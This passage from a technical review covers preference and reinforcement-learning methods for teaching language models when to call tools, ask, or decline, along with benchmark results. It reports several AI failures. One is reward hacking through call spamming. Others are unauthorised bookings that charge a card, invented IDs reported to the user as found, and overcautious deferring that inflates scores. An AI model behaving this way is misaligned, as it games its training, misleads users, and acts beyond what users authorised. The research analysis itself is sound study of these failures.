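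Honesty training uses labels that depend on the model. In R-Tuning, an SFT method that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses for comparison, the starting model first answers the training questions. Each training example then pairs the reference answer with "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. Models that know different things therefore need different labels. Labels for tool calls depend much less on the model. Whether the user gave a date depends on the conversation, and whether `reserve_seat` exists depends on the list of tools. In principle the model can read both in the prompt, so much of its uncertainty is avoidable. Developers can also reuse the same labels for many models.

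Verifiable rewards come from a program that evaluates the response, for example by checking a mathematics answer or running a unit test. Many tool-call rewards are verifiable because a program can compare the model's call with reference calls. The abstention studies above also use such checks. They show that a check can establish whether an answer is right or wrong, but the developer must still choose how much to reward deferring.

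That choice is harder for tools, because the model has more options. A question-answering model that says "I don't know" has finished. An assistant that asks for the date usually gets one, and can then make a correct call. Suppose that the user always replies, that the call is then certainly correct, and that the interruption costs $c$. Asking is worth $d=1-c$, and the threshold becomes

$$q>1-\frac{c}{1+p}.$$

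With $p=1$ and $c=0.2$, the model should call without asking only if it is more than 90% sure. A reward of 0 for deferring, as used in question answering, would lower the threshold to 50%. This calculation does not apply to a request that no tool can serve, because asking gains nothing. A single $d$ is therefore a simplification, since the rewards for asking, looking something up in a calendar and declining outright should differ. A single $p$ is also a simplification, because a needless weather lookup wastes a second while a wrong booking costs the price of a ticket. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the task and the user.

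Even with perfect payoffs, all of these objectives reward correctness, and a correct and necessary call can still be unauthorised. Suppose the user asks for help with a trip to Lisbon on 14 November, and the model books the right flight on the right day and charges the card without asking permission. The call matches the reference, $q$ was close to 1, and the reward is 1. Permission needs its own label because certainty about the arguments does not establish that the user has authorised the call. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which, among other failings, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe.

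## Preference training that ranks correct calls above deferring and deferring above inventing

DPO learns only from the responses in its pairs, so teaching a model to ask about a missing date requires including that question in the pairs. Xu and colleagues did this by adding two actions that earlier tool training had left out. With ChangeTools, the model reports that the offered tools do not fit and requests others. With TalkToUser, it asks the user a question. Both count as deferring, and either one ends the attempt in the test harness. Relign, the published version of their method, ranks correct calls above deferring and deferring above invented calls at each step of a task.

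### From one task to preference pairs

The training tasks come from ToolBench, a collection of about 120,000 examples built on public web services. Xu and colleagues drew 10,000 of them and left 4,000 unchanged. They swapped the tools for unsuitable ones in another 3,000. In the remaining 3,000, a language model rewrote the request to hide values that the tools needed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training. In the December 2024 version of the method, the model attempts each task several times. If any attempt succeeds, the successful one with the fewest invented calls becomes the training example. If all of them fail, the model is trained to use ChangeTools if it had been using unsuitable tools, or TalkToUser if it had been making up values.

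For DPO, the model produces ten responses at each round of a task, and GPT-4o labels them. The three-level ranking allows three kinds of pair: a correct call over deferring, a correct call over an invented one, and deferring over an invented call. For example, the training set would contain three versions of a request to book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon on 14 November. The counts below are made up for illustration.

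| Version of the task | Ten sampled responses | Pairs they can form |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 book 14 November, 2 ask for the date anyway, 1 books 15 November | 14 of a correct call over asking, 7 of a correct call over the wrong date, 2 of asking over the wrong date |
| Date removed from the request | 8 book a made-up date, 2 ask for the date | 16 of asking over a made-up date |
| Only `get_weather` on offer | 9 call `get_weather`, 1 chooses ChangeTools | 9 of ChangeTools over the unsuitable call |

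Asking for the date ranks below the correct call in the first row and above the call with a made-up date in the second. A model can't do well on both just by asking more often, so it has to learn to check whether the request contains a date. But if all ten responses in the second row had booked a made-up date, that task would have produced no preference pair. DPO on a model's own samples therefore has much the same problem as GRPO with a model that never defers.

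The December 2024 version ranked whole attempts instead of single steps. As a result, a successful attempt full of invented calls ranked above one in which the model stopped to ask the user. The ranking also did not distinguish between an attempt in which the model asked immediately and one in which it made up a value, made no progress and then asked. Comparing responses at a single step avoids both problems because it compares the question directly with the invented call at the point where the information is missing.

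### What the scores reward

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 958 tasks, RelyToolBench, to test the method. They made 610 of the tasks unsolvable with the same two edits used in training and left the other 348 solvable. The tasks come from StableToolBench, which caches the tools' responses so that results do not change when a web service goes down. The test prompt explains both ways of deferring to every model, including those not trained with the method.

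The first score is the rate of invented calls, which is the share of the model's calls in each task that the judge considers invented, averaged over all tasks. A task without calls counts as zero, so the rate on its own rewards passivity, and a program that defers immediately on every task gets a perfect 0%.

The reliable pass rate is meant to correct for this by counting only the tasks that the model passes without making up a final answer. But deferring counts as a pass on an unsolvable task. If the judge accepted every deferral, a program that always defers and never calls a tool would pass 610 of 958 tasks, or 63.7%. The Llama-3.1-8B baseline passed 65.3%, only 1.6 percentage points more.

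A third score, benefit-cost utility, also penalizes excess calls. In the December 2024 version, Xu and colleagues gave 20 points for a pass, 0 for a failure, and −10 for a made-up answer. They subtracted another point for each call beyond the necessary number, up to 10 points. They set the necessary number at one for a solvable task and zero for an unsolvable one.

In one of the paper's cases, a user wants to download "the translated document for the job in the project" but doesn't identify the job or the project. The baseline model called one tool with the project ID `project123`, called a second with that ID and the job ID `job123`, and then told the user that it had found both. The test environment had returned results as though the IDs existed, where a real service would probably have returned an error. The model loses 10 points for the made-up answer and 2 for the two excess calls, for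 a total of −12.

The model trained with Relign first tried to list the user's projects, received an error about a missing access token, and then asked the user. It got 20 points for the pass and lost one for the excess call, so it scored 19, while a model that had asked immediately would have scored 20. The deduction seems wrong, because listing the projects is a good way to find the missing ID.

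Utility doesn't fully remove the reward for passivity either. In the December 2024 results, the best trained model averaged 5.5 points on solvable tasks, 11.2 on tasks with missing values and 20.0 on tasks with swapped tools. A program that always defers would get 0, 20 and 20. If the three task types are weighted equally, the program would average 13.3 points and the model 12.2. The scores on solvable tasks are therefore needed to judge whether training made a model more reliable or only less active.

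### Which stage does the work

Xu and colleagues compared Relign with its two stages run separately, with RLHF, and with StepTool, a reinforcement learning method that rewards individual steps of tool use. The rates of invented calls for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Invented calls (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8 |
| RLHF | 50.5 |
| StepTool | 52.9 |
| DPO alone | 46.1 |
| SFT alone | 23.4 |
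| Relign (SFT, then DPO) | 14.6 |

The reliable pass rate rose from 65.3% at baseline to 77.2% with Relign. That is 13.5 percentage points above the program that always defers, so the improvement doesn't come only from deferring more often.

Invented calls fell by 36.2 points, and SFT alone accounts for 27.4 of them. DPO removed 4.7 points on its own but 8.8 after SFT, although there were far fewer invented calls left to remove. RLHF and StepTool made almost no difference, which suggests that training a model to use tools better in general doesn't teach it to hold back from calls it shouldn't make. Reinforcement learning may still be suitable for that, since models in the GRPO studies on unanswerable questions learned to decline when declining earned a reward.

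The stages help with different kinds of task. The average doesn't show this, but the December 2024 results do, because they are broken down by kind of task. That version used GPT-4o mini as its judge and started from a baseline of 61.5% invented calls, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the published ones, but the stages rank in the same order. Each cell gives the reliable pass rate, then the rate of invented calls, both in percent.

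| Training | Solvable tasks | Missing values | Swapped tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.7 / 35.2 | 58.2 / 59.7 | 82.1 / 91.1 |
| DPO alone | 45.1 / 24.4 | 60.6 / 55.2 | 90.2 / 77.2 |
| SFT alone | 40.2 / 32.0 | 56.6 / 63.9 | 100.0 / 0.2 |
| SFT and DPO in one loss | 38.7 / 32.2 | 65.7 / 55.5 | 100.0 / 0.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.0 / 19.8 | 74.7 / 48.1 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

Nearly all of the benefit of SFT came from cases with swapped tools, where the model learned to make no calls at all and invented calls fell from 91.1% to 0.2%. SFT barely helped on solvable tasks, and the rate of invented calls rose on requests with missing values. DPO alone did little to reduce invented calls when tools were swapped, but it reduced them by 10.8 points on solvable tasks and gave the best pass rate on those tasks of any method.

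The last two rows combine the same two kinds of training but differ in where the pairs come from. For the last row, Xu and colleagues trained with SFT first, then sampled the DPO responses from the resulting model, which had already learned to defer. This did much better on missing values, likely because, as in the flight example, a model has to defer sometimes before its own samples can contain a deferral to prefer. Two-stage training also differs from one-stage training in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the pairs come from.

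Two results in this version count against the method. The full recipe passed slightly fewer solvable tasks than the baseline, 35.0% instead of 37.7%, while its average number of calls on them dropped from 3.0 to 1.3. Some of the omitted calls were presumably needed. Where the request lacked a value, the rate of calls with made-up values hardly changed, from 47.9% to 46.6%. Most of the improvement in that column came from fewer unsuitable and repeated calls. The trained model made about a third as many calls per task, so it made up fewer values in total, and it gave up more often afterwards. But it had not learned to ask first, which is what the traveler without a date needs. The old ranking, which ranked asking early and asking late equally, may be partly responsible.

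### GPT-4o on both sides, and edits that match

GPT-4o both labeled the responses for training and judged the test, so the model will learn any consistent error in its labels and the test will miss it. Human assessors agreed with GPT-4o on 92.7% of 150 cases, 50 for each of three verdicts. They confirmed 46 of the calls it had judged free of invention, 45 of those it had marked for made-up values, and 48 of those it had marked for an unsuitable tool.

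The four inventions the judge missed matter most when the measured rate is low. If the judge made errors at the same rates on the published results, the baseline's true rate would still be about 51%, but Relign's could be as high as 20% instead of 14.6%. The improvement would still be large, and the 20% is a rough upper estimate, since it ignores tasks without calls and depends on a handful of disagreements. The sampled cases came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model trained for tools. None came from a model trained on the judge's own labels, which would be the most likely to share the judge's errors.

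There is little evidence from other judges. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) checked 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4 and found that 9% involved hallucination. Its judge, DeepSeek-V3, caught 8 of the 11 evaluation errors that these calls caused. This suggests that it misses about a quarter of such errors, but the sample is small.

The match between the training edits and the test edits is a more serious problem than the judge. A model that has seen 3,000 tasks with unsuitable tools has already practiced the exercise in the swapped-tools part of the test. If the replacement tools have nothing to do with the request, the exercise is also easy. A developer can learn little from a perfect score on it about how an assistant that has `search_flights` will respond when asked to find a train. The hidden-values part has some noise, because the language model that edits the requests is told to leave a request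 unchanged when it finds nothing to hide. Unless someone removed such requests afterwards, a few tasks in that part still contain everything the tested model needs, and a correct call there would count as an excess one.

Independent groups do not seem to have published results on RelyToolBench. The closest outside check is work that trains models to make the same choice using different data.

### When2Call and harder mismatches

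*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) treats the decision whether to call a tool as a choice among four responses: call a tool, ask for more information, say that the request can't be met, or answer directly. All 3,652 questions in the benchmark need a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. The benchmark builds on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test that compares a model's calls with reference calls and measures whether the model refrains from calling when no tool fits (irrelevance detection).

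They deliberately kept the mismatches between questions and tools small. For unanswerable questions, they gave the language model Mixtral 8x22B a tool's description and asked it for a related question the tool couldn't answer. In one example, the tool is a database of student records and the question asks for the students' grades. For questions with a missing value, they picked one required parameter and had Mixtral rewrite the question without its value. They did this only with tools that have at least two required parameters, since removing the only one would leave questions like "What is the current stock price?". Manual checks found problems in 9 of 50 sampled questions that were meant to be unanswerable and in none of 50 with a missing value.

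For training, Ross and colleagues applied the same procedure to a separate dataset, APIGen. They tested SFT and reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), an NVIDIA method related to DPO. Each RPO pair contains the right response and one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. Unlike Relign, this method doesn't rank the wrong responses against each other, so it treats a needless question as no better than an invented call. In half of the RPO data, both responses are calls, and the rejected one lacks a required parameter, has a wrong value, or leaves out one of several calls. These pairs train the model to make calls correctly, while the other half trains it not to make calls when it shouldn't.

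The table shows how many questions of each kind the 8-billion-parameter model got right. The first column of results is for ordinary SFT on tool calls, the second for SFT with the When2Call data added, and the third for ordinary SFT followed by RPO.

| Right response | Ordinary SFT | SFT with When2Call | RPO with When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool (1,295 questions) | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
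| Ask for the missing value (1,062) | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Say that it can't be done (1,295) | 218 | 520 | 850 |

After ordinary training, the model called a tool on 738 of the 1,062 questions with a missing value. SFT with the new data reduced this to 284, and RPO to 259. Training can therefore substantially reduce made-up values even on fairly hard cases. This was in doubt after the first results for reliability alignment. When a question came with no tools, the model chose a tool call 19% of the time after ordinary SFT and 1.2% after RPO.

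In the first row, RPO reduced the model's correct choices to call by 269. Of the 303 questions where the model should have called a tool but didn't, it asked an unnecessary question on 148 and wrongly declined on 138. Compared with SFT on the same kind of data, RPO mostly moved the model toward declining. The RPO model got 330 more questions right in the last row, but 151 and 71 fewer in the other two.

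The loss appears smaller on BFCL, where accuracy on calls was 62.2% after ordinary SFT and 62.5% after RPO, and irrelevance detection rose from 36.3% to 78.1%. When2Call took its questions for the first row from BFCL unchanged, but the two tests measure different things. On BFCL the model writes its own response, whereas the counts in the table come from comparing the probabilities that the model gives to four prepared texts. Mixtral wrote the texts for asking and declining, and the model trained on text in the same style, so their probabilities may have risen because of their wording. Ross and colleagues recommend having a language model classify freely written responses instead, at least for models trained on their data. The RPO model may also have called less often but filled in its calls more accurately, since half of its pairs taught it to do that. The smaller 4-billion-parameter model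 did lose accuracy on BFCL's calls, from 57.9% to 54.0%.

RPO worked in When2Call on a model that had not first gone through SFT on deferring, whereas DPO alone did little for Xu and colleagues. The source of the preferred responses probably explains much of the difference. In When2Call, Mixtral wrote them, so every relevant pair contained a good deferral. In Relign, the model had to produce one itself, but the pairs have the advantage of containing errors the model really makes. Pairing written deferrals, as the preferred responses, with the model's own inventions, as the rejected ones, seems an obvious thing to try.

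Ross and colleagues' results also don't prove that preference training is better than SFT in general. Their RPO data included the damaged calls, which the SFT data did not, and had a different mix of right responses. They made calling the right response to 4,500 questions, compared with 3,000 each for asking and declining, to avoid making the model too cautious. Such a mix sets how sure the model must be before it calls, as the payoff analysis of DPO would suggest.

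### Later work on the same choice

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained two models with about a billion parameters on the When2Call data and compared several losses. A model trained under limits that apply only on average can meet them and still violate them badly on individual inputs. Their own method therefore sets limits for each training question. The right response must have at least a certain per-token log probability, and each of the three wrong responses must stay below another limit. Within those limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a reference model trained for tool calls.

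Each question has its own penalty weight, which grows while the question violates its limit. A limit on the average uses a single weight for all questions, so the easy ones can make up for the hard ones. In the worst 5% of test cases, the average violation was 9.4 with separate weights and 18 with a limit on the average. The two methods stayed about equally close to the reference model, at 7.5 and 7, with overlapping error margins.

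Hounie and colleagues' most useful finding for developers is that their method and SimPO, another preference loss, reached similar overall accuracy but made quite different errors. A limit on the average and a further loss called CPO each made the model better at declining but worse at asking for missing details. A single accuracy figure would not show whether the traveler gets a question about the date or a message that booking is impossible. However, Hounie and colleagues used the multiple-choice format throughout, which Ross and colleagues advise against for models trained on this data.

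*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the four-way choice in reinforcement learning. Its instructions for labeling conversations warn against using a request for information as a safe default. The label must be a call or an answer if the model already has what it needs, and "cannot answer" if no realistic reply from the user would help. These rules address the overcautious errors in the When2Call table, where half of the missed calls were needless questions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also guards against overcaution by including needless refusals among the rejected responses in its DPO pairs.

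NVIDIA has also used preference training against invented calls in an open model, *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Its report on the model (2025) describes DPO on about 50,000 pairs, labeled by whether the answer was correct and how the response used tools. The training targeted only attempts to call a tool when the prompt declared none. The rate of these attempts fell from 1.25% to zero on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where it had been higher, and accuracy improved as well. A harness could block all of these calls without training, but a model that doesn't attempt them can work on the problem instead.

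The preference pairs in *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) include no case where the model should defer. In all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs, the preferred response is a call. The rejected responses come from small models, and up to 75% of the smallest model's rejected responses make no call at all. One rejected response apologizes for having no access to weather data, although the model had a weather tool. Rejecting that apology is right, but because no pair has a context in which it would be correct, a model trained on these pairs can lower its loss simply by calling more.

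Pötzsch and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-3B on four samples of the TOUMAII preference dataset, each with up to 50,000 pairs, using a loss that was half DPO and half SFT. Accuracy on BFCL's calls from real users rose from 76.5% to an average of 77.6%, but irrelevance detection fell from 76.0% to between 65.8% and 69.2%. When they trained the same model in the same way on a preference dataset from the ToolRM project, irrelevance detection stayed between 75.0% and 77.9%, so the loss function did not cause the drop. In conversations where a needed function was missing, the four models trained on TOUMAII were correct 14.5% to 17.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the original model.

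## Reinforcement learning rewards that score each call

Reinforcement learning needs a numeric reward for every rollout, whereas preference pairs record only which of two responses is better. For tool calls, a program can usually compute this reward by comparing the model's calls with the reference calls for the task. The comparison takes little compute and always gives the same result. But the developer has to decide how much credit to give a partly correct call and how much to penalize an extra one, and some of these choices have ruined training runs.

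### From reference calls to a score

Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to find and book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon on 14 November. The task has two reference calls, `search_flights` and `book_flight`, each with an origin, a destination and a date. The program parses the model's calls and tries to pair each one with a reference call. It can check the tool's name, then the names of the parameters, then their values.

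A correct value can look wrong if it is written slightly differently from the reference. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with chains of two to six calls. Their program lowercases text and rounds numbers to six decimals before comparing arguments. References can also go out of date. Some of the chemistry tools query live services, and the researchers dropped 57 of 1,623 training questions because the recorded calls no longer gave the recorded results.

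Let $m$ be the number of reference calls, $n$ the number of calls the model made, and $k$ the number that match. Recall is $k/m$, the share of the reference calls that the model made. Precision is $k/n$, the share of the model's calls that were in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}.$$

The table scores three answers to the booking request.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
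|---|---|---|---|
| Both reference calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both reference calls and four weather lookups | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only `search_flights` | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F1 is higher for the answer that leaves the traveler without a ticket than for the one that books the flight and also checks the weather in four cities. With two reference calls, making two extra calls lowers F1 as much as leaving out one necessary call. With $m$ reference calls, the tie comes at $m/(m-1)$ extra calls, so in any task with three or more reference calls, two harmless extra calls lower F1 more than leaving out a necessary one.

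F1 also determines how sure the model should be before it makes another call. If the next call is correct with probability $q$, the expected score becomes $2(k+q)/(m+n+1)$. This is higher than the current score exactly when $q > k/(m+n)$, which is half the current F1. After a correct search the score is 0.67, so booking raises the expected score if it is more than one-third likely to be correct. In the earlier payoff analysis, a penalty of 0.5 with no reward for deferring gives the same one-third threshold. The F1 threshold can never exceed one half, and it is zero for the first call because F1 is zero before any calls are made.

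### Call spamming

A reward based only on recall doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model can raise its score by calling every tool. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps, without SFT beforehand, so that only the reward shaped its behavior. The reward was recall over tool names and arguments in one run, and F1 over the same items in another. The table gives the results on tool names, in percent.

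| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.09 | 86.17 | 85.62 |
| Recall reward | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 |
| F1 reward | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 |

The recall reward worked as designed, and the model found nearly all of the reference calls. But the model made 18.33 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the references. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It performed far worse than the untrained model, and 97% of its attempts ran out of budget before it gave an answer.

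Dariani and colleagues tried three versions of the F1 reward. Models trained on them stayed within 0.1 of the reference number of calls and always gave an answer. The highest F1 on tool names was 95.38, and they attribute the whole gap between this and 32.82 to the precision term. But the version that reached 95.38 does not check the arguments of the calls. A fairer comparison uses the version that differs from the recall reward only in precision. It reached 92.11, so the effect is still very large.

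Models can also make too many calls without any training. In the same test setup, untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 36.70% and a recall of 84.90%. Training with the F1 reward and argument checks raised precision to 95.31% and recall to 93.64%.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested rewarding precision alone. They built training tasks by splitting a question into sub-questions and writing a small Python tool for each. Their reward counts solved sub-questions instead of matched calls. If the model solves $\hat{n}$ of $n_0$ sub-questions with $c$ calls, recall is $\hat{n}/n_0$ and precision is $\hat{n}/c$. The model can therefore earn full credit for a route nobody wrote down in advance, which a program that compares calls would mark as wrong even if it were equally good.

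Training on recall alone made conversations grow rapidly until training collapsed, as in the chemistry study. With precision alone, the model made fewer and fewer calls and could no longer handle tasks with several steps. This run also collapsed, though later. Calls dropped off because another call raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be right than the average call so far. After one correct call, precision is already 1, so further calls can lower it but not raise it. With F1, conversation length stayed steady.

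Rewarding precision, however, requires training tasks in which the model can choose a wrong tool. Tian and colleagues compared three models trained with different sets of available tools. The one offered only the tools that a task required never had to reject a plausible but wrong one, and it did worst. Adding random tools from other domains helped, and adding tools with a range of similarities to the right ones helped more.

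Rewarding calls can also make final answers worse. After SFT, Dariani and colleagues trained three models further with the F1 reward, which does not score the final answer. All three chose tools more accurately. The share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct rose by 3.0 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.5 for Qwen3-4B, but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was 11 questions out of 200, so some of it may be chance. Adding a reward for reporting the tools' values did not help, because the scoring program required exact digits. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, while 92% were within 1%, so the model often lost reward for sensible rounding.

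### When the right number of calls is zero

If a user asks which country Lisbon is in, there are no reference calls, so $m$ and $k$ are both zero. F1 is then 0 if the model makes any calls and 0 divided by 0 if it makes none. If the code returns 0 for the undefined case, the model gets the same reward for answering directly as for calling every tool it has, so the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

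*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward for these cases, which is 1 if the model makes no call and 0 otherwise. It applies to 1,122 of the 13,517 training examples. This reward discourages invented calls on these prompts but not invented results, because it ignores the text of the response. A model earns 1 whether it asks a useful question, declines, or makes up a flight number.

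*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning only on tasks that need a call. This is because its reward averages over the reference calls and would give every response 0 if there were none.

### How much a partly correct call should earn

All-or-nothing rewards are the simplest. Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1, an NVIDIA method from 2025, gives a reward only if the format and the tool calls are both correct. A valid call that books the wrong date gets no reward, just like broken JSON. The criterion for success is clear, but a model that rarely meets it gets little to learn from.

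ToolRL, also from 2025, gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues describe its reward as the sum of separate scores for the tool name, the parameter names and the values. They object that such a sum can reward arguments attached to the wrong tool. For example, `search_flights` and `book_flight` take the same three arguments. If the user only wants to see the flights and the model books one, every parameter name and value matches the reference. With equal weights, the call could earn two-thirds of the full reward even though it charges the user's card without permission.

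MATCH therefore gives credit for arguments only if the tool name is correct. A correct name earns 0.4. If the set of parameter names is also exactly right, the call earns another 0.3, and if all the values are right as well, it earns the last 0.3. The mistaken booking earns nothing. MATCH pairs each reference call with the best unused call that has the same tool name, then averages the scores over the reference calls. Leftover calls don't affect the reward, so the reward is a form of recall.

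Liu and colleagues compared the three designs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same 4,000 training examples. The table shows the runs that used all the data in every epoch. API-Bank is another tool-calling benchmark, and the last column covers one part of BFCL V3.

| Reward | API-Bank (%) | BFCL V3 (%) | Irrelevance detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47 | 53.91 | 77.85 |
| ToolRL's sum | 64.32 | 57.73 | 76.02 |
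| MATCH's gated score | 66.67 | 59.62 | 77.27 |

Partial credit accounts for most of the improvement, and gating adds about two points on each benchmark. MATCH's main results of 72.19% and 62.87% also depend on a schedule that picks training examples whose difficulty is close to the model's current ability. With that schedule, the gated score beats ToolRL's sum by 6.9 points on API-Bank and 2.8 on BFCL.

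The choice of reward made almost no difference to irrelevance detection. All three runs scored well above the untrained model's 62.66%, even though MATCH had excluded the examples where the right response is not to call. This is surprising because preference training on calls alone lowered the same score in TOUMAII. The results may differ because the two kinds of training penalize different responses. Many of the rejected responses in TOUMAII were refusals, while many of the responses that a reward for correct calls discourages are wrong calls.

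It is also surprising that MATCH, which has no penalty for extra calls, did not produce a model that spams them. Liu and colleagues split longer tasks into single steps and trained on each separately, so their model could not keep calling tools for a dozen turns as the chemistry model did. A developer who uses the same reward for whole conversations should probably add a precision term.

### A reward with five parts

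Abdelaziz and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against 20 working servers that offer 343 tools and keep track of state, so a bank transfer changes the balance. Their reward is

$$R = 0.5V + 0.5C + 0.15E + 0.2N + 0.1A.$$

$V$, validity, averages three equally weighted checks over the model's calls: whether the tool exists, whether the required parameters are present and have the right types, and whether the call runs without an error. $C$, coverage, is the share of reference steps that the model completed in an acceptable order. It compares tool and parameter names but not values. $N$ is the share of the model's calls whose tool name appears in the reference, a kind of precision. $A$ is the share of argument values that match, among calls that match by name and parameters.

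$E$ is the charge for extra calls. The model gets a budget of $B = m + \lceil m/2 \rceil$ calls, half as many again as the reference has, rounded up. Beyond that,

$$E = -0.5\,\frac{n-B}{B},$$

and within the budget it is zero.

This reward and F1 rank the two imperfect answers to the booking request in opposite orders. Out of a possible 1.30, the answer with both reference calls and four weather lookups scores 1.09, and the one that only searches scores 1.05. The search-only answer scores higher under this reward only when the other answer makes at least six extra calls, whereas under F1 it scores higher when the other makes at least three.

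Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B, removing one part at a time. They also tried a flat budget, in which the penalty starts as soon as the model makes more calls than the reference. The columns are BFCL's multi-turn tasks; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and T-Eval, which tests separate skills such as planning.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
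| All five parts | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without the charge for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

A strict penalty gave worse results than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks. This makes sense for tasks where the model has to explore before it acts, because the reference records only one successful route, which the model doesn't know in advance. Removing the penalty did not cause a collapse like the one in the chemistry study, possibly because the tool-name term still favored answers with few irrelevant calls.

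Abdelaziz and colleagues put too much trust in the individual differences. When they regenerated the training data with another language model, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that comparison as within noise. Nearly all of the changes in the first column of the table are smaller than 6.4 points.

The comparison with SFT on the same examples is stronger because it covers four models. The reward-trained models did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. On τ²-bench, SFT lowered three models' scores by 5 to 14 points, while training with the reward raised all four models' scores by 3.5 to 6.8 points.

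### Charging for an invented call, or withholding credit

Depending on the reward rule, an invented call can score lower than making no call, the same, or higher. A lower score penalizes the invention, while an equal score only withholds credit. The table shows the reward each rule gives a single response when the user has asked for a booking on 14 November and `book_flight` is the only reference call. It omits small formatting bonuses and counts an average over no calls as zero.

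| Response | All-or-nothing | F1 with arguments | MATCH | *Synthesize and Reward* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books 14 November | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Books 15 November | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| Looks up the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Calls the undefined `reserve_seat` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no call and asks for the date | 0 | 0 | Below 0 | 0 |

None of these rewards penalizes a lone invented call. The all-or-nothing reward and F1 only withhold credit for it, so the model scores no lower by guessing than by asking. GRPO still makes a wrong call less likely if other rollouts in the group got it right, but it gives the model no incentive to ask rather than guess.

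Partial credit even rewards some inventions. A booking on the wrong day keeps 70% of the reward in MATCH and 97% in *Synthesize and Reward*, which assigns only 0.1 to all the argument values together. MATCH also gives a fixed penalty when a required call is missing, so asking the user for the date scores lower than calling a tool that does not exist. Asking is a mistake in this task because the user gave the date, but a model that overlooks the date learns from these prompts to guess rather than ask, and it may also guess when the user has left the date out.

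Most of these rewards fall when the model adds an invented call to correct ones. If the model makes the two reference calls of the original task and then calls `reserve_seat`, F1 drops from 1 to 0.8, and the score in *Synthesize and Reward* drops from 1.30 to 1.07. An all-or-nothing reward that requires an exact match drops to zero, while MATCH's reward stays at 1.

Rewarding any call that runs gives the model even less reason to avoid making up values. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains models that can write their own tools and store them for later use. The models earn a reward for a correct final answer, and smaller ones along the way for a usable plan, a properly registered new tool, and any call that executes and returns valid output. A call that books a flight on a made-up date can earn that last reward. The training also applies strict penalties for redundant calls and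 failed attempts to create a tool, but not for made-up values that the tool accepts.

This is less of a problem in their setting than it would be for the travel assistant. Their models answered mathematics and research questions with a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search, where a wrong call wastes time and the reward for the final answer provides a check on the result. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still encourage superficial hacking, and that many of the tools their models wrote were trivial.

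The BFCL multi-turn tests include conversations in which a needed function is missing and others in which the user leaves out a parameter. The table compares accuracy on them before and after reinforcement learning. For the two models from *ASTRA*, the "before" accuracy was measured after SFT.

| Model | Missing function (%) | Missing parameter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *ASTRA*, 14B | 25.5 → 56.0 | 48.0 → 48.5 |
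| *ASTRA*, 32B | 40.0 → 65.5 | 46.0 → 48.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, *Synthesize and Reward* | 14.0 → 29.0 | 14.5 → 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, *Synthesize and Reward* | 31.5 → 32.0 | 19.5 → 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *Synthesize and Reward* | 14.5 → 18.0 | 10.0 → 13.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, *Synthesize and Reward* | 23.5 → 30.0 | 26.0 → 24.0 |

The large gains are all in the first column. Part of the *ASTRA* gain there recovers accuracy lost during SFT, which had lowered the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.5% to 25.5%, but the final score is well above the original 39.5%. On missing parameters, gains are small, and one model's accuracy fell.

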